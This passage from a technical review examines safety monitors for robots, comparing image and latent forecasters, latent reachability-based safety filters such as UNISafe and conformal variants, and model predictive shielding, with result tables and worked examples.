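The study describes three designs. The direct classifier outputs the label in one pass, and engineers have to retrain it for each new horizon. The image forecaster generates the future image, which a separate evaluator classifies. The latent forecaster compresses each image into a short vector, predicts later vectors, and passes either those vectors or images decoded from them to an evaluator.

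Mao and colleagues conclude that forecasting before classifying works better than classifying directly. Their results table covers four direct classifiers and four latent forecasters, and the table below shows the best of each. F1 combines precision and recall, with "safe" as the positive class. The last two columns give the false acceptance rate, the share of unsafe cases classified as safe.

| System | Frames ahead | F1, direct | F1, forecast | False acceptance, direct | False acceptance, forecast |
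|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.04 | 94.55 | 25.48% | 16.75% |
| Racing car | 120 | 80.89 | 89.35 | 35.30% | 23.98% |
| Racing car | 180 | 75.09 | 79.03 | 42.80% | 34.29% |
| Cart pole | 10 | 99.65 | 99.65 | 5.31% | 3.09% |
| Cart pole | 20 | 94.45 | 99.11 | 22.27% | 16.92% |
| Cart pole | 30 | 95.21 | 95.21 | 34.39% | 28.28% |
| Donkey car | 30 | 88.99 | 88.18 | 24.89% | 28.87% |
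| Donkey car | 60 | 83.73 | 83.73 | 31.29% | 27.23% |
| Donkey car | 90 | 77.18 | 77.18 | 38.66% | 36.71% |

Forecasting has a clearly higher F1 score on the racing car and at the middle horizon of the cart pole. It ties or scores lower everywhere else. In all four ties, the scores match to the second decimal, which is odd for different networks and may be a copying error.

Even on the racing car, the advantage of forecasting images depends on one forecaster, which turns each image into discrete codes and predicts them with a transformer. The other three forecasters all have lower F1 than every direct classifier at 120 and 180 frames. Between 60 and 180 frames, the best forecaster lost 15.5 points of F1 on the racing car and the direct classifiers lost 12 to 14, although the study argues that direct classifiers degrade faster as the horizon grows.

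The case for forecasting is stronger on false acceptances, which matter more to a monitor. At 120 and 180 frames on the racing car, every forecaster classified fewer unsafe cases as safe than every direct classifier did. But no design is good enough to use as it stands, because at the longest horizon even the best predictor for each system classified between 28% and 37% of unsafe cases as safe.

The image forecaster's own results appear only in the earlier version of the study, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), and they are very poor. On the racing car at 20 frames, the direct classifier had an F1 of 96.7 and the better latent forecasters scored about 94. The image forecaster scored 37.8 with the best of three evaluators and 6.7 with another. With that second evaluator, it accepted only 0.6% of unsafe cases, but its F1 implies that it also accepted only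 about 3% of safe ones. On the cart pole, it accepted every unsafe case at 3 frames and rejected every case from 6 frames on.

That version also reached the opposite conclusion about forecasting. Direct classifiers outperformed forecasters, and the gap widened at longer horizons. The conclusion had changed by 2025 because latent forecasters had improved. The 2023 image forecaster was a small recurrent network, far weaker than today's video models, so its failure is weak evidence about what those models can do.

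### When the judge meets a forecast

In use, an evaluator trained on real images has to judge generated ones. In the 2023 study, some racing-car forecasts had inverted colors, with the track lighter than its surroundings. To measure how distortion affects evaluators, Mao and colleagues hand-labeled 500 strongly distorted forecast images for each system. They tested an image evaluator, a latent evaluator and an image evaluator that adapts to each new image.

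| System | Evaluator | F1, real images | F1, distorted forecasts | False acceptance, real images | False acceptance, distorted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Image | 99.56 | 63.94 | 0.42% | 52.78% |
| Racing car | Latent | 98.79 | 65.73 | 2.15% | 30.82% |
| Racing car | Adapted image | 97.13 | 81.65 | 0.62% | 7.07% |
| Cart pole | Image | 99.66 | 67.21 | 0.53% | 21.51% |
| Cart pole | Latent | 99.67 | 69.14 | 0.61% | 18.34% |
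| Cart pole | Adapted image | 99.06 | 76.52 | 1.34% | 16.72% |
| Donkey car | Image | 96.20 | 93.03 | 2.69% | 18.25% |
| Donkey car | Latent | 97.19 | 92.21 | 3.05% | 11.97% |
| Donkey car | Adapted image | 96.05 | 94.14 | 3.21% | 9.15% |

The racing-car image evaluator was almost perfect on real images but missed more than half of the unsafe cases on distorted ones, so testing only on real images would not have revealed the problem.

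The latent evaluator is the safer choice when forecasts are poor, because it had fewer false acceptances than the image evaluator on distorted forecasts. The study claims more generally that latent evaluators beat image evaluators on both F1 and false acceptances, but its results don't fully support this. The image evaluator had fewer false acceptances on real images for all three systems, and a higher F1 on the donkey car's distorted forecasts.

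Adaptation works on one picture at a time and needs no labels. It makes several copies of the picture, altered for example by rotation or a change in contrast, and averages the evaluator's probabilities over them. It then changes the evaluator's weights by one small step to reduce the entropy of that average, −Σ p·log p, which is lowest when the evaluator confidently gives the same answer for every copy. This cut false acceptances on the racing car from 52.78% to 7.07%. It helped much less on the cart pole, and on a mixed set of ordinary and distorted cart-pole forecasts, the adapted evaluator accepted slightly more unsafe cases than the unadapted one.

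The evaluator can also be confident and wrong. If a forecast clearly shows the car on the track when it will actually be on the grass, all the altered copies will show it on the track too, and adaptation can only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles visual distortion but not unfamiliar trajectories.

Shan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training the guard on generated pictures from the start. Each picture shows the predicted result of one chunk, and its label comes from what happened when the robot ran that chunk, so the guard can learn what the generator's mistakes look like. This training and the short horizon of only about a second probably explain much of why forecasting helped there.

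Mao and colleagues also calibrate their predictors by sorting predictions into bins and bounding the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the actual share of safe cases in each bin. For the racing car, the bound averages about 0.09. If the predictions in a bin with that bound average 80% safe, the actual share should lie between about 71% and 89%. This is useful for planning, but it doesn't limit how many unsafe actions get through.

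### Hidden hazards and wasted pixels

Some hazards, like the shared folder's permission, never appear in the image. Mao and colleagues restrict their method to systems whose safety can be judged from the sensor data, and give stress inside an aircraft's components as an example of what it would miss. *AutoGUIWorld* (Hunyuan AI Data Team, 2026) uses an image generator to draw the next screen, and notes that a screenshot leaves out file contents and the internal state of applications.

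A generator can also add objects, as in one DeepMind clip where a new object appears while the gripper is handling a different one. The frame looks realistic, so a judge that checks only for realism would pass it. The DeepMind team finds the model weakest when the gripper is touching small objects, which is also when a robot is likely to drop or break something.

An image forecaster also has to predict the parts of the picture that don't matter for safety. Mao and colleagues trained theirs to minimize the average squared error over 4,096 pixels. A hazard ten pixels in size accounts for about 0.2% of that average, so predicting the grass correctly reduces the error more than predicting the hazard correctly. One of the 2023 evaluators for the racing car used little of the image, cropping it to the area around the car and checking the average brightness.

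Generating full-size video takes too long for a monitor that has to respond before the robot moves. The driving model that Seo and colleagues use starts from 921,600 random numbers to produce 25 frames, and they say current models take several minutes per forecast. Shan and colleagues reduce their check to 32 milliseconds by generating one small frame per camera in two denoising steps, which presumably loses some fine detail. *Pre-VLA* (2026) evaluates the proposed commands before any video model runs, which avoids the rendering time but leaves the monitor without a predicted image of the outcome.

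### Video models as safety tests for robots

Speed matters less before deployment. Engineers can run a robot's policy inside a video model, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone. The policy chooses an action based on a generated image, the model generates the next image, and this repeats until the task ends.

The DeepMind team used this to look for unsafe behavior by adding hazards to pictures of a robot's table, then running the policy in video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behavior. This is encouraging, but the team doesn't report how many predicted hazards failed to appear in reality or how many real ones the video missed.

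Most of the numbers concern success rates instead. In the DeepMind study, which included more than 1,600 real trials, the video model ranked eight policies well but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates across six policies, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate, because a model that predicted half of every policy's real success rate would have a correlation of 1. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) therefore recommends using such results mainly to rank policies.

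A safety test also has to reproduce failures accurately. *SC3-Eval* (2026) checks whether a generated run fails in the same way as the real one, and finds that small inconsistencies build up until the generated run ends differently. Zhang and colleagues compared failures in more detail by running the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven video models and in a reference environment, usually a conventional simulator.

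On a set of two-armed tasks, the video models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Rerunning the reference simulator gave a difference of 6 points. The models' predictions of which policies fail at which stage had almost no correlation with the reference results (−0.12 to 0.10), compared with 0.90 for the rerun. In one block-sorting task, 66% of the reference runs failed while grasping the small block. One video model predicted 6% for that stage and most of the failures during placing.

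Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy start failing. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. The models understated the change in 95.2% of the 420 comparisons on these tasks.

A model can understate a change and still be too pessimistic. On a second set of tasks, three models predicted 0% success both before and after a change that actually lowered success from 100% to 70%. So no simple correction, such as always assuming that things will go a bit worse than the video shows, will fix the predictions.

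The real-robot part of the benchmark covers only two tasks on a humanoid, with four policies for each. Errors in the frequency of failure types ranged from 9 to 24 points, and the best model on one task was often mediocre on the other. These tests are harder than a monitor's job in one respect, because the video model must predict a whole task from its own earlier output, whereas a monitor gets a new camera image before each forecast.

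Random forecasts often miss rare failures, which is a problem for both uses. If a spill appears in 5% of a video model's forecasts, ten random forecasts will all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). Seo and colleagues therefore search for the failure. They adjust the starting noise step by step to raise the vision-language model's "yes" score for a described failure, with a penalty that keeps the noise typical of a random draw. On 100 robot runs that had failed, this raised the share of failures that appeared in the generated video from 54% to 94%.

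All 100 runs were failures, so that result doesn't show how often the search produces a false one. In a toy driving problem with known physics, the method rarely raised false alarms, but without the penalty it produced many crashes that could not have happened. The search also can't find failures the model has never learned. A driving model trained without collisions failed to generate them even when steered toward them, and its steered samples matched the description "a collision occurs" less well than random samples from a version trained on crashes.

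## Predicting latent vectors

A monitor can predict a latent vector in tens of milliseconds, while predicting video takes minutes. However, no one can read the vector, so every check on it has to be indirect.

### Inside a latent safety filter

The basic design comes from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025). An encoder turns camera images and the robot's position readings into a vector z, which had 544 numbers for a simulated car and about 98,000 for a real robot arm. A transition model f predicts the next vector from z and a proposed action a. A failure classifier l(z) returns a positive number if the scene z represents looks safe and a negative one if it shows a failure, such as candy spilled on the table. For the arm, people labeled the training images by hand, which is far easier than writing a formula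 for a spill.

The classifier recognizes only failures that have already happened. If a robot yanks an open bag upward, the candy will fall out whatever the robot does next, but for a moment the scene still looks fine. The filter therefore needs a value function V, which satisfies

V(z) = min( l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) )

The value of a state, V(z), is the lower of its current safety score and the value of the best state the robot can reach from it. V(z) therefore measures how safe the robot will be at its worst moment if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid a failure. Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and have mostly used it to prevent collisions, where they can write down the positions and equations of motion.

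Suppose a robot holds an open bag that can only be level, tipping or spilled. When the bag is level, the robot can hold still and keep it level, or jerk it and start it tipping. Once the bag is tipping, every action leads to a spill, and a spilled bag stays spilled. We can solve the equation by setting V equal to l in every state, then applying the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing.

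| State | l | Best next state | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.0 | Level | min(1.0, 1.0) = 1.0 |
| Tipping | 0.4 | Spilled | min(0.4, −1.0) = −1.0 |
| Spilled | −1.0 | Spilled | min(−1.0, −1.0) = −1.0 |

At run time, the filter predicts the vector that would follow the proposed action and computes its value. If the value is above a threshold ε, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it runs a backup action, the one that leads to the highest value. Suppose ε is 0.3, the setting for the real arm, and the robot proposes to jerk a level bag. The next state would be "tipping", with a value of −1, so the filter makes the robot hold still. A monitor that used only the classifier on the same forecast would have allowed the jerk, because the classifier's score for "tipping" is 0.4, which is above the threshold.

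This filter forecasts a single step and relies on V for everything later. Nobody can solve the equation exactly for vectors this long, so the researchers approximated V with reinforcement learning, improving V and a backup policy together by trial and error inside the world model. The imagined runs were short, 25 steps for the car, because longer ones drift away from anything in the data. To make the learning settle on one answer, the researchers also added a discount factor γ, slightly below 1:

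V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min( l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) )

The discount γ limits how early V can reveal an unavoidable failure. Suppose failure is unavoidable in n steps, every state before it looks perfectly safe (l = 1), and the failure itself has l = −1. Then V = 1 − 2γⁿ, which is positive, indicating safety, once γⁿ falls below one half. If γ is 0.9, this happens when the failure is seven or more steps away. If γ is 0.9999, which Kim and colleagues used for the wax filters described below, V can in principle reveal the failure almost 7,000 steps ahead.

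### A car, three blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues began with a simulated car that moves at constant speed near a round obstacle, because the true V for this problem is known. Their filter learned from images of 2,000 random drives. They compared it with a filter trained the same way on the car's true position and the true definition of failure. The image-based filter accepted 1.4% of the unsafe states and refused 2.7% of the safe ones, while the comparison filter accepted 5.0% and refused 1.0%. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, the image-based filter's backup policy avoided the obstacle 240 times and the comparison filter's did so 246 times. Working from images therefore sacrificed little performance, at least in a scene where the camera shows everything that matters.

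In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against collisions would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the end of the run, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The researchers also tested a filter that used the same world model but learned the risk of a future failure instead of the worst margin. Each version ran 50 times:

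| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk-based, loose threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk-based, strict threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did best on every count, but one run in five still ended with a fallen block.

For the real arm, the world model learned from 1,300 runs with an open bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that spilled candy. To get a reliably bad policy, the researchers trained one on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, which made lifting the bag by its closed end look harmless. This policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 lost a single Skittle. A good policy lost one Skittle in total with the filter and one without it, so the filter did not hinder it.

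These numbers are small, but they are decent evidence that a latent monitor can prevent a harm that is very hard to write as an equation. The recorded spills were necessary because a filter can steer away only from outcomes its world model can predict. This means someone usually has to cause the failure first, somewhere it does no damage.

### When the sensors miss the hazard

Kim and colleagues studied two ways missing information makes these filters fail. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is currently violating the safety requirement. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it happens, but earlier observations don't reveal that it is coming.

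Their example of an estimation gap is a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must stay below 72°C, and the arm's ordinary policy keeps it still, so the filter has to lift the pan in time. A filter with only a color camera failed in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera, which shows temperature directly, always lifted the pan in time.

The color-camera filter intervened well before the limit on average, but its backup policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. This seems to be partly because the world model had not learned the effect of lifting the pan. In one recorded lift, the model predicted the change in the picture well enough but predicted that the lift would end in overheating.

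In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up while it is in a hot zone, but the color image shows the damage only after it leaves. The filter trained on color images learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone. No failure was visible there, so the filter's value function rated staying as safe while the vehicle overheated. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle out before it got too hot.

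In the rice-bottle task described earlier, spills are hard to predict from camera images alone, because a camera shows spilled rice but not whether a closed bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

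Engineers can check for an estimation gap before deployment. Let Y be the label, safe or unsafe, and X the observation. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|X) measures the uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. The difference is the mutual information, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), and dividing it by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. To estimate this share, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the encoder's output and measured how well its probabilities fitted new labels.

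| Task and sensor | Uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, color camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, color camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

Plain accuracy makes the color camera look good enough for the wax, but only because most frames are safe.

This diagnostic can't detect a prediction gap. The color camera scores 0.962 on the rice task because spilled rice is easy to see, while the touch sensor, the one that turned out to help, scores only 0.221. A second test therefore gives the world model three time steps from a recorded run, has it predict 16 more from the actions alone, and compares its classifications with what happened. On the rice task, overall scores were almost the same with and without touch (F1 of 0.991 and 0.988), presumably because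 most cases were easy. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

The best remedy is a better sensor, but the wax experiment suggests that the robot may need it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model to reconstruct both color and infrared images from color images alone. This training can't add information to a color image, and the diagnostic stayed low, at 0.15. Yet the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had probably learned that lifting reduces the danger, even though it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

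The tradeoff was that this filter acted too early. It intervened at an average of 0.52 on the infrared brightness scale, with a wide spread, when the limit was 0.75. The filter with a working infrared camera intervened at about 0.70. Lifting a pan of wax too soon does little harm, but stopping a surgical robot too soon might itself cause harm.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues calibrated the threshold without changing the world models. To catch enough spills, the camera-only monitor had to reject any action sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, whereas the monitor with touch could use a threshold of 24%. The lower threshold is why the camera-only monitor rejected so many harmless pours of an empty bottle.

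### Outside the training data

A latent filter can fail on unfamiliar objects even when it has every sensor it needs. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement that was known to spill candy, with the filter switched on. The filter had trained only on red Skittles bags and a wooden table, but it also prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. The researchers suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar but that the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

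A world model can also predict a safe outcome for a situation absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car and a forbidden region that never appeared in the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving into the region, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. A classifier that received only the predicted vector would label it safe.

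Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next vector, each as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Where the data were plentiful, the networks agree, and where the data were missing, they tend to differ. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The subtraction removes ordinary noise, which all the networks predict alike, and leaves their disagreement. The filter then replaces l(z) in the value equation with

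min( l(z), κ·(ε − u) )

Here ε is the highest uncertainty the filter tolerates and κ is a positive scaling constant. This number is negative if the predicted state looks like a failure or the prediction is too uncertain, so V now steers the robot away from both.

In a test with a forbidden region that was missing from the data, UNISafe accepted 93% of safe states and rejected 95% of unsafe ones. Raising its threshold, ε, by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it rejected to 43%. A version that judged how unusual the predicted vector was, without considering the action that led to it, rejected 56% of unsafe states, as one would expect if bad predictions resemble vectors from the training data.

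The researchers also ran 1,000 simulated trials in which an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter, but it intervened five times as often and left more tasks unfinished. The simpler measure, which doesn't separate disagreement from noise, led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but far more unfinished tasks. When a real robot arm replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

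Disagreement is an imperfect warning because all the networks can be wrong in the same way. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that in Dreamer, the type of world model used in many of these experiments, disagreement reflects uncertainty about a single step but doesn't reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long imagined run. Such runs drift toward regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree again even as the prediction moves further from reality.

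Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, therefore measure the model's error directly. At each step, their filter computes the prediction error as the distance between the vector the model predicted and the one the encoder produces from the new camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next prediction, and it evaluates the proposed action by the lowest value of V within that radius. When recent errors are small, q is small and the filter behaves almost like the original one. Larger errors increase q, so the filter accounts for states worse than the one the model predicts.

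The radius q comes from adaptive conformal inference, a form of conformal calibration that keeps adjusting during use. The filter sets q so that a share αₜ of past errors lies above it. With a target of 20% and the step size of 0.05 in these experiments, αₜ falls by 0.04 if the next error is larger than q and rises by 0.01 if not. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds q. A separate calibration caps q to keep the search from going too far from the prediction.

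In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed, because all its networks kept predicting the old speed, and the car crashed. Another adaptive filter, ACoFi, checks whether the value function's estimates are consistent from one step to the next. The estimates stayed consistent because the value function had learned from the same wrong model, and that car crashed too. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, so Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

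They also made 480 runs on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. In normal conditions, all the filters rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed. When the arm jerked the tomato out, both UNISafe and the new filter still worked well. When the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. Searching for the lowest value roughly doubled the computing time, from 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

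In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures once the researchers disturbed the world model, but it often stalled, and Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks. Their filter reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it can't help if the first bad prediction leads straight to harm. It also can't help when the encoder discards a hidden variable, as in the cart-and-pole example.

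### Adjusting an action instead of replacing it

The filters so far either let an action run or replace it completely. This can prevent harm and still ruin the task, because the backup policy knows nothing about the task. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. The filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that doesn't use up the safety margin too quickly. If Q(z, a) is the value after taking action a, the rule is

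Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α·(V(z) − ε)

With α at 0.85, each step may use at most 15% of the remaining margin. For example, if V(z) is 0.60 and ε is 0.05, the filter can choose any action with a Q of at least about 0.52.

The value functions described above work badly with this rule. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the failure classifier, whose output jumps from clearly safe to clearly unsafe at the edge of failure. V has the same jump, so nearly all actions look equally safe to the filter until the last moment. V also learns mostly from the backup policy's actions, but the filter has to judge actions close to the task policy's.

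They made two changes. A penalty on steep slopes made the classifier's output change gradually, without any new labels, and V learned from a mixture of backup and task actions. With the Skittles bag, they compared the filters over 60 runs each, from three starting positions:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Spilled | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Switching to the backup policy | 38% | 0% | 62% |
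| Barrier function, ordinary classifier | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Barrier function, smooth classifier | 80% | 0% | 20% |

In a separate test with an unsafe lifting motion, leaving the task actions out of training led to spills in 20% of runs, even with the smooth classifier.

This filter scores up to 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds to find the closest safe one. It can do so only because Q scores each action from the current vector, without running the world model. When the researchers predicted the next vector for each candidate instead, the computer ran out of memory at 50 candidates. Training Q still requires the world model, but at run time the filter makes no forecast to compare with what happened.

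Whether a monitor should forecast the next vector or score the action directly depends on the encoder. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, tested both on a simulated humanoid that had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. With the DINO encoder, which supports accurate predictions, violations fell from 3.52 per episode with direct scoring to 1.86 with forecasting. With R3M, whose predictions were poor, they rose from 1.88 to 8.14, more than the 4.98 averaged with no filter.

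### Checking a vector no one can read

Probes test whether an encoder kept some piece of information. If a simple probe can recover the wax's temperature from the vector, the encoder kept it. A failed probe is inconclusive because the mutual-information estimate is only a lower bound, so the temperature may be missing or may be present in a form that a linear probe can't use. Probing current vectors also reveals little about predictions, as the rice task showed.

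A good failure classifier doesn't ensure a good filter, so the only convincing way to test a filter is to run it. Tabbara and colleagues found that DINO gave some of the best classifiers on three tasks, but when the filters scored actions directly, it didn't produce the fewest violations on any of them. V has to recognize the states that lead to a failure, which depends on dynamics that a classifier doesn't need because it only has to recognize the failure itself.

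Some world models include a decoder that turns a vector back into an image. Cao and Bansal used one to see why their filter had intervened in the vase task. The decoded forecast looked different from the decoded worst case within the radius, which suggested a toppling vase. Such images can help an engineer understand why the robot stopped, but the search can reach vectors that match no possible scene, so a decoded worst case may show something that could never happen. A decoded image can also be right when the verdict is wrong, as it was for the lifted pan. And a color image can't show temperature, however good the decoder is.

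To test the value function V itself, Tabbara and colleagues made saliency maps by covering small patches of the camera image one at a time and measuring how much V changed. When a car faced an obstacle, only two of the encoders they compared produced filters whose value depended mainly on that obstacle. Saliency maps can expose a filter that gets the right answer for the wrong reason, but they explain its behavior only on the images tested.

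Another approach lets people see the safety requirement, even if they can't see the forecast. In Agrawal, Seo and colleagues' *AnySafe* (2025), a user shows the robot an image of what to avoid, such as objects swept into a certain part of a table. The filter then keeps the robot away from states whose vectors are too similar to the image's vector. However, a person can't tell from the image which states the encoder will treat as similar. Similarity between the raw vectors often didn't match people's judgment, so the researchers trained an extra network to bring the two closer.

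Calibrated thresholds give the most exact statements about latent filters, but each covers only one part of the system:

| Calibrated quantity | What the guarantee limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spill probability (rice task) | Share of spill-causing actions the monitor accepts | How many harmless actions it refuses |
| Disagreement between networks (UNISafe) | How often it flags familiar situations | How many new hazards it misses |
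| Similarity to a user's image (AnySafe) | Share of matching failures it fails to recognize | Errors in the value function |
| Prediction error (Cao and Bansal) | Share of steps with an error beyond the radius | Whether those errors cause harm |

Only the rice calibration limits false acceptances of actions. The calibration bounds can also be loose. Under Cao and Bansal's theorem, with the settings for the tomato task, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of the steps plus 17 additional steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that is 56% of the steps. The filter worked much better than this in practice, so the evidence for it comes from the 480 runs, not the theorem.

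A limit on false acceptances also does not control what happens after a refusal. Mootz and colleagues prove that a calibrated latent filter, whatever its encoder, keeps the chance of leaving the recoverable states at each step at or below the chosen miss rate. This guarantee holds only if the backup policy always keeps a recoverable system recoverable. With the color-camera filter in the wax task, the backup policy left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials, and even a perfect monitor would have handed control to that policy.

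## Predicting physical quantities in model predictive control

A monitor can guard against a bad backup policy by simulating the backup before an action and allowing the action only if the backup would still work afterwards. The simulation has to cover many steps, and control engineers usually run it on an explicit model of named quantities, such as position, speed and temperature.

### Keeping a way out

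Model predictive control chooses actions by repeated simulation. At each step, the controller measures the state x and searches over sequences of actions, using the model f to compute the states each sequence would produce. It rejects any sequence that breaks a constraint, such as "stay 10 cm from the shelf", and selects the remaining sequence that minimizes a quantity such as time or energy. It then executes only the first action of that sequence, measures the state again and repeats the search.

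A safety monitor only has to confirm that the proposed action leaves a way back to safety, without planning the task itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) does this with a fixed backup policy and a set of invariant states, from which the backup policy can keep the system safe forever. For a walking robot, these might be the states in which it stands still. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can reach an invariant state from it within N steps without becoming unsafe on the way. The monitor simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup policy. If the action leads to a recoverable state, the monitor allows it. Otherwise, the backup policy acts for one step, and the monitor checks the next proposal.

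Suppose a warehouse cart drives at 1.8 m/s toward a shelf 1.10 m away. It chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.9 seconds and 0.81 m to stop. If the policy proposes holding that speed for one step, the cart will be 0.92 m from the shelf and can still stop 11 cm short, so the monitor allows it. A second step at that speed would leave only 0.74 m, which is too short to stop in, so the monitor brakes instead. A monitor that forecast only the next state would have allowed both steps, because neither ends in a collision.

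*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a predictive safety filter that searches for a backup plan instead of testing a fixed policy. Given a proposed action a, the filter looks for a sequence a₀, a₁, … whose first action is as close as possible to a. The sequence must keep every predicted state within the limits and bring the system to a terminal set, a region where a simple controller can keep it safe. If a valid plan starts with a, the filter runs a unchanged. Otherwise, it runs the closest action that starts a valid plan, so it can slightly adjust an action that Bastani's monitor would replace.

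Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal set was a region around the hanging position, so the filter let the pendulum rise only while it could find a way to bring the pendulum back to that region within 20 steps. The learning policy broke limits without the filter, but with the filter it reached the top after eight practice episodes without breaking any.

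### Why safety persists

Suppose the filter has a valid plan and executes its first action. If the model is right, the system arrives at the plan's second state, and the remaining actions still lead to the terminal set. The filter then looks for a new plan of full length. If it finds one, it executes that plan's first action and repeats the process. Otherwise, it follows the rest of the old plan, which is one step shorter. In the worst case, it follows the old plan to the end and the terminal controller takes over, so the system always has a safe way to continue.

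Bastani's argument is similar. From a recoverable state, the monitor either allows a move to another recoverable state or runs the backup policy, which by definition stays on a recoverable path. Neither argument requires the proposing policy to be good. A slow computer isn't dangerous either, because the monitor can reject any action it can't check in time.

The argument does require several other things:

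- The system starts in a state with a valid backup plan.
- The model predicts the next state correctly.
- The monitor knows the current state, including where the obstacles are.
- The terminal set is safe for good. A parked cart qualifies only if nothing else can drive into it.

*Predictive control barrier functions*, a later paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), warns that even small deviations from the model can put the system in a state with no valid plan, where the filter fails. They add a second optimization that always has a solution because it permits temporary constraint violations, and that steers the system back to states where the original filter works. Other versions of shielding relax the assumption of a known, deterministic model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) allows random dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement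 Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

### How a small error grows

Let dₖ be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after k steps. Suppose the model is wrong by at most e in any single step. Its Lipschitz constant, L, limits how much it can magnify a difference: if two states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions from them under the same action are at most L·d apart. Each step therefore multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most e:

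dₖ₊₁ ≤ L·dₖ + e

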